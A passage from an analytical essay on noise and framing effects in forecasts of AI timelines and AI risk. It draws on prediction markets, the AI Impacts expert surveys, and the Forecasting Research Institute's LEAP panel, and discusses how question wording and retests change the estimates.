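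Noise could hardly produce a gap that size. In the earlier example, one person's answer had a noise standard deviation of 0.71 log-odds, and averaging ten such answers with independent errors would reduce it to 0.22. Samotsvety's members could have influenced each other, so their errors may not have been independent. But even if they had all made the same error, the gap would be more than three and a half times the typical size of that error.

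Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since the two forecasts are not exact duplicates. The reader took the lower figure from a series of Metaculus questions about catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity. A takeover that left most people alive would count toward Samotsvety's 25% but not toward that figure. Samotsvety also assumed that nothing else went badly wrong first, which pushes its estimate up a little. Metaculus now has a narrower question, also not an exact duplicate of either forecast, about whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Its 168 forecasters put the chance at 1%.

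One of Samotsvety's forecasters criticized forecasting on Metaculus as shallow because members have an incentive to answer many questions quickly. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI had done as much work as it takes to read one long report on AI risk. Anyone can join Metaculus, whereas Samotsvety chose its members for their records. This could plausibly explain a lasting difference between the groups, but their records don't show which was right. On resolved questions, this forecaster was about as accurate as the whole Metaculus community, slightly worse when questions closed and better over their full lifetimes. Metaculus also had a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good records, and it only narrowly beat the ordinary one, scoring 0.438 against 0.426 when questions closed (higher is better). These scores also measure skill only on questions that close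 within a few years.

Another explanation is the scoring incentive. A forecaster who gives human extinction a 0% chance loses no points if it happens, because no one would be left to score the forecast. Someone who cares only about points therefore does best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. People in the discussion treated this partly as a joke, and one thought its effect might be minimal. It would bias everyone's answers downward, so comparing two groups with the same incentive wouldn't reveal it.

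The forecaster who defended the 25% also warned readers not to overestimate its precision. Most of the gap probably reflects different definitions and a stable disagreement between two groups that had put very different amounts of work into the question. Measuring how much of it was noise would have required asking both groups again soon afterwards with the same wording.

### How to duplicate a market on purpose

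Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question is deliberate, but it isn't an experiment, because its traders can see the original and chose which site to use. A proper test would need identical text, separate traders and an equal subsidy.

Researchers could write 50 new questions about AI and open two copies of each, with the same wording, deadline and judge. New questions are better than popular ones because traders can't look up existing forecasts on Metaculus. A separate coin toss for each trader on each question would decide which copy that trader could see. Assigning each trader once for all 50 questions would be simpler, but a few confident optimists could then end up in the same group and raise its prices on every question. The 50 price gaps between copies would then provide much less independent evidence than they seemed to.

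The subsidy is the money that the organizers put into a market so that people always have something to trade against. The same trade would move the price more in a copy with half the subsidy. The organizers should also pay the same interest on money in both copies. They would record the two prices at the same moment every day and convert them to log-odds.

Half the mean squared difference between the copies would then estimate the noise variance. The copies would differ only by chance, so there would be no average gap to subtract. With 50 pairs, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 20%. Adding a third copy with slightly different wording, such as "announces" in place of "claims", would show how much small wording changes add to the gap between near-duplicates.

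Splitting the traders also leaves each market with half the crowd, so the test would measure the noise of a smaller market than people would normally use. It would still not measure any error the two crowds share.

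## Expert surveys repeated with new wording and new respondents

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI controls who answers which copy of a question, which the platforms in the previous section did not do. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the survey with various partners since 2016. Each wave goes to a new sample of people who recently published at leading AI conferences and repeats most of the old questions, a design that survey researchers call a repeated cross-section. Within each wave, the organizers also randomly assign people different versions of some questions. Comparing the answers shows how much a group's forecast changes with the year, the respondents and the wording.

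*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, which went to 1,634 authors from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and got 352 replies (21%). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to about 4,300 people, a random half of the authors from the same conferences in 2021, and 738 replied (17%). The October 2023 wave added four more venues and a $50 reward. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%), as described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also covers the 2022 wave. In July 2025, replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon", but the journal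 version appeared three months later without them. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, with a 20% response rate, falls between the first two waves.

With response rates this low, the forecast may depend on who replies. The organizers described the survey vaguely in their invitations so that people with strong views about AI would not be more likely to open it, and their checks found no response bias large enough to change the results much. But the mix of respondents still matters, because in 2016 Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of Asian respondents between two waves could make the group's date several years earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

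### From individual answers to one date

Respondents forecast when HLMI will become feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming science continues without major disruption. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with one parameter for shape and one for scale, to these three points to estimate that person's probability of HLMI by any year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three experts gave 90%, 50% and 10% for HLMI by 2047, the average would be 50% and the headline date would be 2047.

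Averaging the experts' curves mixes disagreement with personal uncertainty. Suppose half of the experts are sure that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and the other half are sure it will arrive in 2075. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2035 and to 100% in 2075, so it looks like the forecast of one very uncertain person, although nobody in the sample is uncertain. Noise, meaning random errors in people's dates, also spreads out the average curve. In 2023 the average curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and a minority with very early dates could have produced most of that 10%.

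Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, which limits the influence of extreme answers. This made the curve steeper and moved the 2016 date from 2061 to 2058. Minor changes to the code and data cleaning moved AI Impacts' 2022 date from 2059, as first reported, to 2060. Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that combining answers by medians changes the aggregate curve a lot, but he had very low confidence that it is an improvement.

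### Asking for a year or for a probability

All the questions about dates come in two versions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a mistake in the first survey that the organizers kept so that the waves would match.) The organizers assign each person to one version at random for the whole survey, so a difference between the two groups' dates must come from the wording or from chance.

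The fixed-years version produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities version in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the aggregate date for even odds of HLMI was 34 years away among respondents given fixed years, 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities, and 24 years away for the two groups combined. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, objected that the first survey offered no statistical analysis to support the difference, and that it was unclear which version was more accurate. The repeated surveys have largely resolved the statistical objection, but it is still unclear which version is more accurate.

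Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors is associated with an outcome, on the logarithm of the number of years within which each respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities version was −0.570, which corresponds to multiplying the number of years by e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57, or answers about 43% shorter. The paper's text mistakenly gives the reduction as 57%. With a standard error of 0.195, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 61% shorter, which includes the halving found in 2023.

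Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites this result to add that it is not statistically significant after Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study tests many factors at once. Their warning is fair for a single survey with more than a dozen factors. But there was already evidence for this factor's effect in the 2016 survey, and an effect in the same direction in four surveys is very unlikely to be chance.

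Nobody knows why the wording matters so much. One possible reason is that some people misread the fixed-years version. In 2023, the organizers threw out answers from 206 respondents whose probabilities fell as the deadline moved further away. The total chance by each date cannot fall like this, but some of these people may have been giving the chance for each separate period. Someone who answers 20%, 30% and 50% for successive periods, the second ending at 20 years, means a 50% chance within 20 years, but the analysts would read it as 30%. The organizers removed answers that summed to 100% only if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere, so other people who misread the question this way may have stayed in the data and made the forecast dates later.

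### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents answered a nearly equivalent question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. But in 2023 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and the same chance of full automation by 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in every wave.

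Grace and colleagues list several differences between the questions that may help explain the different answers. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Before answering the automation question, people gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made full automation seem further off. For that last occupation, people most often named one in computing or mathematics, the category that includes their own jobs. Some people may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and given dates for adoption.

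Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance in their own area of AI had been covered since they started working in it. Assuming a constant rate of progress, the median answer implies reaching human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years from the HLMI question and 93 from the automation question. An accurate summary of what AI researchers believed in 2023 has to include all three figures, since choosing one for a headline is mostly a choice of question wording.

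### Which changes between waves are more than chance

The organizers kept the wording of the HLMI question the same, so the forecast dates it produced are easier to compare across years. The dates from the automation question are less reliable because fewer people answered it.

| Wave | Even odds of HLMI | 10% chance of HLMI | Even odds of full automation | 10% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
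| 2016 | 2061 | 2025 | 2138 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2029 | 2164 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2027 | 2116 | 2037 |

To see how much of a change could be chance, analysts use bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample at random from the actual respondents, so that some people appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the aggregate curve. After thousands of repeats, the range that contains 95% of the curves is a confidence interval. Grace and colleagues graph these intervals, and the 2023 interval for HLMI is narrower than the 2022 one. They warn that it is narrower only because more people replied, and the individual forecasts are as scattered as before.

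The aggregate probability for a given year is an average over respondents, and the standard deviation of percentages can't be much more than 50 points. With 461 people answering the HLMI question in 2022, the standard error of the average was at most 50/√461, or 2.3 points. The aggregate curve rises by roughly one point a year around its middle, so the error in the date was at most about 2.3 years. The same rough calculation gives at most 3.1 years for the 259 people in 2016 and 1.2 years for the 1,714 in 2023.

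The one-year change between 2016 and 2022 is therefore well within sampling error, as is the two-year difference that Zhang and colleagues found between 2016 and 2019 when they applied one method to both surveys. The 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 is about five times its standard error. Grace and colleagues tested this change among the people who were given fixed probabilities, using a method that ignores the most extreme answers. They found that a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times.

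The automation dates are much less precise, because the curve is so flat that a small error in probability becomes a large error in years. Applying the same method to the 97 people in 2016 and the 202 in 2022 gives a standard error of about 16 years for the difference between the two waves. The date moved 26 years later between those waves, which could easily be chance. In 2023 it moved 48 years earlier, which probably wasn't chance (p = 0.0052).

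The obvious explanation for the changes in 2023 is news, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two waves. The wider set of conferences is an unlikely explanation, because respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed less than the HLMI forecast. Of the 32 tasks in both waves, 21 had forecasts that moved earlier and 11 had forecasts that moved later, with an average change of one year. If each forecast were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in nine.

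One change in the task forecasts may not have reflected new information. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 tasks, and the date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. This looked like a response to progress in language models, especially since the new wording was stricter, requiring that someone had achieved the task in public and not just that it was feasible. But Zhang and colleagues had also replaced the 10, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-years version with 1, 5 and 10 years, which may have suggested to respondents that these things would happen soon. Each task also had only about 36 forecasts. The later waves went back to the original years, and 15 of 18 tasks then had *later* dates than in 2016.

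### Questions about human extinction

Since 2022, the organizers have also asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly give people different versions of this question. Everyone also gets an older question, in which they divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

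| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first question, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

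Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so the probability in the second question can't be higher than the one in the first, but respondents gave higher answers to the second. When AI Impacts first noticed this in 2022, it suggested that the cause might be noise, because different people had answered the two questions, or the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge a more detailed story as more likely because it fits what people already imagine.

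The 2023 repeat helps to decide between them. In 2022, the means differed by 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so chance was a reasonable explanation. In 2023, with many more respondents, they differed by 3.2 points in the same direction, with a standard error of about 1.2. We would expect this kind of repeated difference if the wording had an effect.

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median is likely to be 5% or 10% rather than 7%. It reaches 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. That share was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, so a difference of four points doubled the median.

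The older question gives the opposite result. It covers anything "extremely bad", which is broader than extinction, but in 2023 the same people gave it a lower mean than any of the direct questions. Unless they consider permanent disempowerment less than extremely bad, the question's format must have affected their answers. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give some to each and leave little for the worst. The mean for "extremely bad" also fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the mean for extinction from AI advances hardly changed. Someone who saw only the older question would have concluded that researchers had become considerably less worried. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, under their own definition of HLMI.

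These effects are tiny compared with one from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 project that collected forecasts of catastrophes from superforecasters and experts. Its organizers also asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in more than one way. According to Grace and colleagues, answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when people saw example odds of other rare events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, gives the effect of wording as a factor of 750,000, the difference between 5% and about 1 in 15 million. That is 13.5 in log-odds, while the gap between Samotsvety's 25% and Metaculus's 2% was less than 3.

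People who rarely think about small probabilities may use 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely". Examples of rare events show them that probabilities can be far below 1%, but may also pull their answers down to the odds in those examples. The effect of the examples doesn't show which answers are closer to people's real opinions, or whether they had any.

Experts should be less susceptible to this effect because they are used to numbers. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents who had thought more about the effects of advanced AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, so they doubt that examples would sharply lower these respondents' answers. This is weak evidence, since people may think about the subject because they are already worried, and they may have thought about AI risk without comparing it with the odds of rare accidents. Nobody has randomly assigned AI researchers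 to the two formats.

### A question that readers took for another

Wording can also mislead readers of the results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the first results from its LEAP panel. Panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

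LEAP panelists forecast the percentage of the panel that would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* shows why this percentage can be very different from the scenario's probability. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the percentage is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

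Nobody can recover the experts' beliefs about progress from the published figure, because different beliefs can produce the same forecast. If a panelist forecasts a share of 23% and expects the panel to make mistakes at the same rates, she thinks rapid progress has only a 4% chance. If she instead expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 5% to choose it when progress is not, she thinks the chance is 20%.

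Some panelists probably also misunderstood the question, which ran to three and a half pages. One panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said he had. The survey may therefore contain answers to at least two different questions, with no way to tell them apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, defended the design. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the forecasts can be scored against a count of the panel's votes. Forecasting the vote also separates a stubborn panelist's own view from how he expects his colleagues to vote. Karger added that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted much of this but thought that people mainly wanted to know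 what experts believed about AI, and suggested also asking for the probability directly.

The forum post that started the dispute also criticized the scenarios. Even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress than that had no scenario to choose, and seeing such robots presented as the minimum may have raised their other forecasts.

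The institute still uses the panel's opinion to settle some questions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and the panel's date of 2050, mentioned earlier, is the median answer to the second part. Because of the 20% chance that the panelists don't agree before 2100, the year by which agreement is as likely as not is later than 2050. It is roughly 2057, based on the median expert's quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

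### Whether framing effects are noise

There is a good argument that framing effects are more like bias than noise. Noise averages out when more people answer, but the difference between fixed years and fixed probabilities was as clear with thousands of respondents as with hundreds, and it goes in the same direction every time. A second sample with the same wording would show the same effect, so comparing the two samples would not reveal it. Framing effects also matter little for comparisons over time, as long as the organizers keep the same mix of wordings. The 13-year change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys did not depend on which version is better, because both surveys gave the two versions equal weight.

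On the opposite view, the effect of wording counts as noise for the person who reads the forecast. If a researcher could just as well have chosen either wording, the published date depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The effect is like the severity of the tough judge in *Noise*, which is systematic for that judge but a matter of luck for the defendant. Unlike a forecaster's tendency to give early dates, a difference caused by wording doesn't reflect a theory about AI.

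On this view, the pair formula applies to the two versions. The waits of 17 and 34 years differ by 0.69 log-years, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49 between wordings, or a range of about 15 to 39 years around a typical wait of 24. The sampling error in 2023 was at most 1.2 years in 24, or 0.05 log-years, so the choice of wording mattered about ten times as much as the choice of respondents. Wording also mattered more than the news, which moved the forecast from 2060 to 2047. Counted from 2023, that change shortened the wait from 37 years to 24, or by 0.43 log-years. The difference between the questions about tasks and occupations is 1.35 log-years, which gives a standard deviation of 0.96.

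Whether the framing effect should be treated as noise depends on the comparison. For a trend within one survey, the effect is constant and mostly cancels out. When two surveys with different wordings disagree, the effect is part of the difference between them, and anyone who doesn't know how the questions differed can't tell it from noise. A government that relies on the date from a single survey should allow for variation between wordings as well as sampling error, because a different wording would have produced a different date.

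Averaging over wordings reduces this arbitrary part but does not remove error that all the wordings share. For example, both versions of the HLMI question could give dates that are too late. Two versions are also too few to show how much wordings vary in general. With ten versions, each written by a different researcher and assigned at random, the estimate of the variance would have a relative standard error of about 47%. The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would have provided about 170 respondents per version.

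## The same AI experts asked again

Two research teams have asked the same experts the same question about AI twice. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with respondents to the 2016 survey. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question to its LEAP panel after nine months.

### Three years between answers

Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to usable HLMI forecasts from 2016. These 49 saw the HLMI question with its old definition and in the same format as before, so each person answered exactly the same question twice. Twenty-seven had the fixed-probabilities version and 22 had the fixed-years version.

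| Panel's aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 2105 | 2134 |
| Chance of HLMI by 2050 | 31% | 18% |

The 14-year delay in the middle row could be chance. According to the researchers' randomization tests, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if it made no difference which round an answer came from (p = 0.10 on one measure of the distance between the two curves and 0.11 on another).

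They also tested each format separately. Among people given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years fell from 10% to 4%, and the median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10% (p = 0.03). Among people given fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI went from 47 years to 40, which moves the date only from about 2063 to about 2060 and was not a significant change (p = 0.86). The evidence that the delay came from only one format is thin. The unrounded p-value for the fixed-years group is 0.0257, slightly above the 0.025 that Holm's correction requires when there are two tests. A significant result in one group but not the other also doesn't show that the groups differ, and a rough comparison of the two test statistics gives p ≈ 0.15 for the difference.

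News doesn't obviously explain the delay either. The new sample that Zhang and colleagues surveyed at the same time had lived through the same three years of AI research as the panelists, but it gave nearly the same HLMI date as the full 2016 sample and expected most specific milestones earlier. The panelists were not typical of the 2016 respondents, since 14% of them had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply again. That might explain why the panel's dates were a little late to begin with, but not why they became later.

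### How a steady average can hide unsteady people

Zhang and colleagues take their results as a sign that researchers' HLMI forecasts are stable over time, but this is a finding about groups. If 1,000 researchers each chose an HLMI date by drawing a card from a box, and did so again three years later with the same box, the two averages would be almost identical, although nobody had a settled opinion. Individual errors cancel in an average, so the noise in the average of 49 independent answers has only a seventh of the standard deviation of the noise in one answer. The full 2016 sample and the new 2019 sample agreed closely even though they consisted of different people.

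Measuring individual noise requires each person's change in forecast date, or the correlation between the first and second answers. The paper's tables include neither for the HLMI question, but some other published figures show how much individuals changed their answers.

In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 97 years in 2016 and 100 years in 2019, but the mean fell from 11,315 years to 625. When a group's mean falls by a factor of 18, at least one person's answer must have fallen by at least that factor, or 2.9 log-years. Even if the other 26 people had repeated their answers exactly, that one change would give a noise standard deviation of about 0.4 log-years. But someone who answers with more than 11,000 years probably means "perhaps never", and may later write a smaller number without having changed their opinion much.

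The question that asks people to divide 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI gives a better estimate. The researchers scored the effects from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad" and used each person's probabilities to calculate an expected value. The 68 people who answered in both years averaged 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019.

The paper gives standard errors for the 2016 average and for the change in it. Multiplying these by the square root of 68 gives a standard deviation of 0.71 between people and 0.76 for the changes in individual answers. By the pair formula, the noise variance is half of 0.76², or 0.29, which is 57% of the variance between people. If answers were as spread out in 2019 as in 2016, the reliability is about 0.43, with a standard error of about 0.1. The group's average moved by less than 0.01, but individual answers typically moved by about three quarters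 of the distance between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good".

Some of those changes were surely real, since three years is long enough to rethink how HLMI would affect the world. Reliability over a few weeks would therefore probably be higher than 0.43, perhaps between 0.5 and 0.7, as found for casino guesses and earnings expectations. But this estimate is for opinions about HLMI's effects, and forecasts of when HLMI will arrive may be more or less reliable.

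The paper also contains ten pairs of individual answers about milestones. Its tables describe the distribution of answers for each milestone, and when only one panelist in a format forecast a milestone, the distribution is that person's answer.

| Milestone | What the person estimated | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | Years until 50% chance | 200 | 5 |
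| Group images of unfamiliar objects | Years until 50% chance | 5 | 10 |
| Write a bestselling novel | Years until 50% chance | 50 | 70 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | Chance within 10 years | 0% | 25% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | Chance within 10 years | 20% | 10% |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | Chance within 10 years | 20% | 60% |
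| Handle telephone banking | Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | Chance within 10 years | 75% | 99% |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Chance within 10 years | 90% | 99% |

Each panelist forecast three milestones, so some of these pairs may come from the same person. One panelist went from expecting a 200-year wait for the Putnam milestone to expecting five years. This person probably did not have a settled opinion in 2016.

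The milestone questions were only near-duplicates, though, because Zhang and colleagues had made the wording stricter and the deadlines nearer. Their paper describes the new wording, and its tables for the panel show the new deadlines. Markus Anderljung, a coauthor, wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman (2022), *2022 AI expert survey results*, that panelists had received exactly the same questions as in 2016, including the milestones. That is true of the HLMI question but not of the milestones.

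Ten years was the nearest of the three deadlines in 2016 and the furthest in 2019. People may give a low probability for the nearest deadline and a higher one for the furthest, whatever the deadlines are. That would explain why six of the seven ten-year probabilities in the table rose. The fixed-probabilities format used the same probabilities in both years, and its milestone dates moved later overall (p = 0.04), as one would expect from a stricter definition. News about AI should have moved the forecasts in both formats in the same direction.

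### Whether early HLMI dates go with early milestones

If people have a general view of how fast AI is progressing, those who expect HLMI early should expect other milestones early too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people in the new 2019 sample. They used the number of years in which a person thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving to predict the number of years in which the same person thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. They put both numbers on a logarithmic scale and allowed for some milestones being harder than others.

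A coefficient of 1 would mean that someone who expects to wait twice as long for HLMI as a colleague also expects to wait twice as long for the milestones. The coefficient was 0.067 in one version of the model (p = 0.70) and 0.045 in the other (p = 0.79). Experts who expected to wait twice as long for HLMI expected to wait only about 5% longer for the milestones, and that difference could easily be chance.

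Noise is one possible explanation, because random error in the HLMI dates pulls the coefficient toward zero. On average, the estimate equals the true coefficient multiplied by the reliability of the dates. With a reliability of 0.6, an estimate of 0.067 implies a true coefficient of about 0.11, which is still very small. For a true coefficient of 0.5 to look like 0.067, the reliability would have to be about 0.13, much lower than in any of the retests described so far. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.39. With a reliability of 0.6, a true coefficient of 0.5 would produce an average estimate of 0.30, which is inside that interval, while a true coefficient of 1 would produce 0.6, which is well outside it. So noise and sampling error together could hide a moderate relationship but probably not a strong one.

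The method of calculating the dates also adds some error. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 50 years has not said when that chance reaches 50%, so the analysts extrapolated the date from a fitted curve. Two people with almost the same opinion could be assigned dates decades apart because one wrote 10% and the other 15%.

The other possible explanation is that people have separate beliefs about the two subjects. The 2019 sample as a whole gave even odds of AI beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by the end of 2022, of robots folding laundry by 2026 and of AI proving publishable theorems by 2044. HLMI requires machines to do nearly all economically relevant tasks, so its date depends on the hardest ones. A researcher can confidently expect laundry-folding robots soon and consider them irrelevant to when machines will run a company. Some milestones also depend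 on whether anyone tries to reach them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI might have been able to win at Angry Birds by 2022, but that no large organization had tried.

Separate beliefs seem more likely to be the main explanation, because noise alone would have to be extreme to produce a coefficient so close to zero. Asking both kinds of question again soon after the first answers would settle this, because it would measure the reliability of the HLMI dates and allow the coefficient to be corrected. The 2016–2019 panel is too small for this, with fewer than ten people forecasting most of its milestones in each format.

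### LEAP and its repeated question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a much larger attempt to follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and planned to run it for three years. It began with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each month, the panelists answer questions on a new topic and explain their forecasts in writing. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the spread in forecasts to forecasters' own uncertainty and half to disagreement among them, but that disagreement includes noise.

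The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeated an earlier question. In the summer of 2025, it had asked the panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale from the statistician Nate Silver called the Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities.

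| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so changes in who answered did not cause the shifts in those two groups. The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" (38%) in 2025 to "technology of the century" (43%) in 2026. The institute doesn't state how many members of the public answered twice.

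### Separating news from noise over nine months

Noise moves individual answers in different directions, while news that most people interpret in the same way moves them in the same direction. The LEAP results show both patterns. Of the 264 people, 74% gave an expected level within one point of their earlier answer, 15% gave one more than a point higher, and 11% gave one more than a point lower. One point is a large change, equal to the full distance between electricity and agriculture on the scale.

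If the individual changes followed a bell curve, these percentages would imply a standard deviation of about 0.88. The fit is rough, because such a curve would have an average change of only 0.08, less than the institute reported for either group. With 264 people, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a rise of 0.20 or more is very unlikely to be chance. But the standard deviation is more than four times the experts' average change. Each change contains the noise from two answers, so the variance for one answer is half of 0.88², or 0.39, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.62 levels. This includes differences in how people reacted to news, so the noise itself is probably smaller.

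The largest changes in people's answers show little evidence of a common cause. About 40 of these were upward and about 29 downward, a split that chance would often produce if both directions were equally likely. Some people who moved down may have had reasons, such as companies being slow to make money from AI. But if news caused most of the large changes, more of them should have gone in the same direction as the average.

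The experts had news to react to in those nine months. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers the wave of November and December 2025, gives an example. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The hard part had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and solving one more would have added nearly seven percentage points. Even so, a panelist who had expected 14% would have had good reason to raise other forecasts about AI.

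A rise shared by many people can have causes other than news, such as the shifts between sessions that Curley and Golden found. Most panelists were also using this scale for the first time in the first LEAP wave. But if unfamiliarity with the scale had caused the shift, the public's average should also have risen noticeably, and it hardly moved. This suggests that the increase came from something experts and superforecasters followed more closely, most likely the news about AI. The comparison is only suggestive, since members of the public might react less to everything. Part of the rise may also be a shared overreaction to the news, which only the outcome, or perhaps a later correction, can reveal.

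### What monthly waves could reveal

So far LEAP has two rounds of one question, too few to separate noise from changes of opinion with any precision. A third round would make it possible to use Heise's formula. If 264 people took part and the correlations were those of the earlier example, an error of up to one standard error in the correlation between the first and third rounds would put the estimated reliability between 0.68 and 0.83. That range is less than half as wide as the one for a panel of 49.

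The monthly schedule also allows a simpler comparison, between short and long gaps, because the effect of news builds up over time and noise does not. Suppose the variance of people's changes is 0.54 after one month (an invented figure) and 0.78 after nine (the rough figure for the repeated question). The extra eight months add 0.24, or 0.03 a month. Subtracting one month's 0.03 from 0.54 leaves 0.51 for a gap of zero, and half of this, about 0.26, is the noise variance. News would then account for about a third of the nine-month variance. The institute could find the real one-month figure by asking a random half of the panel the same question again a month later.

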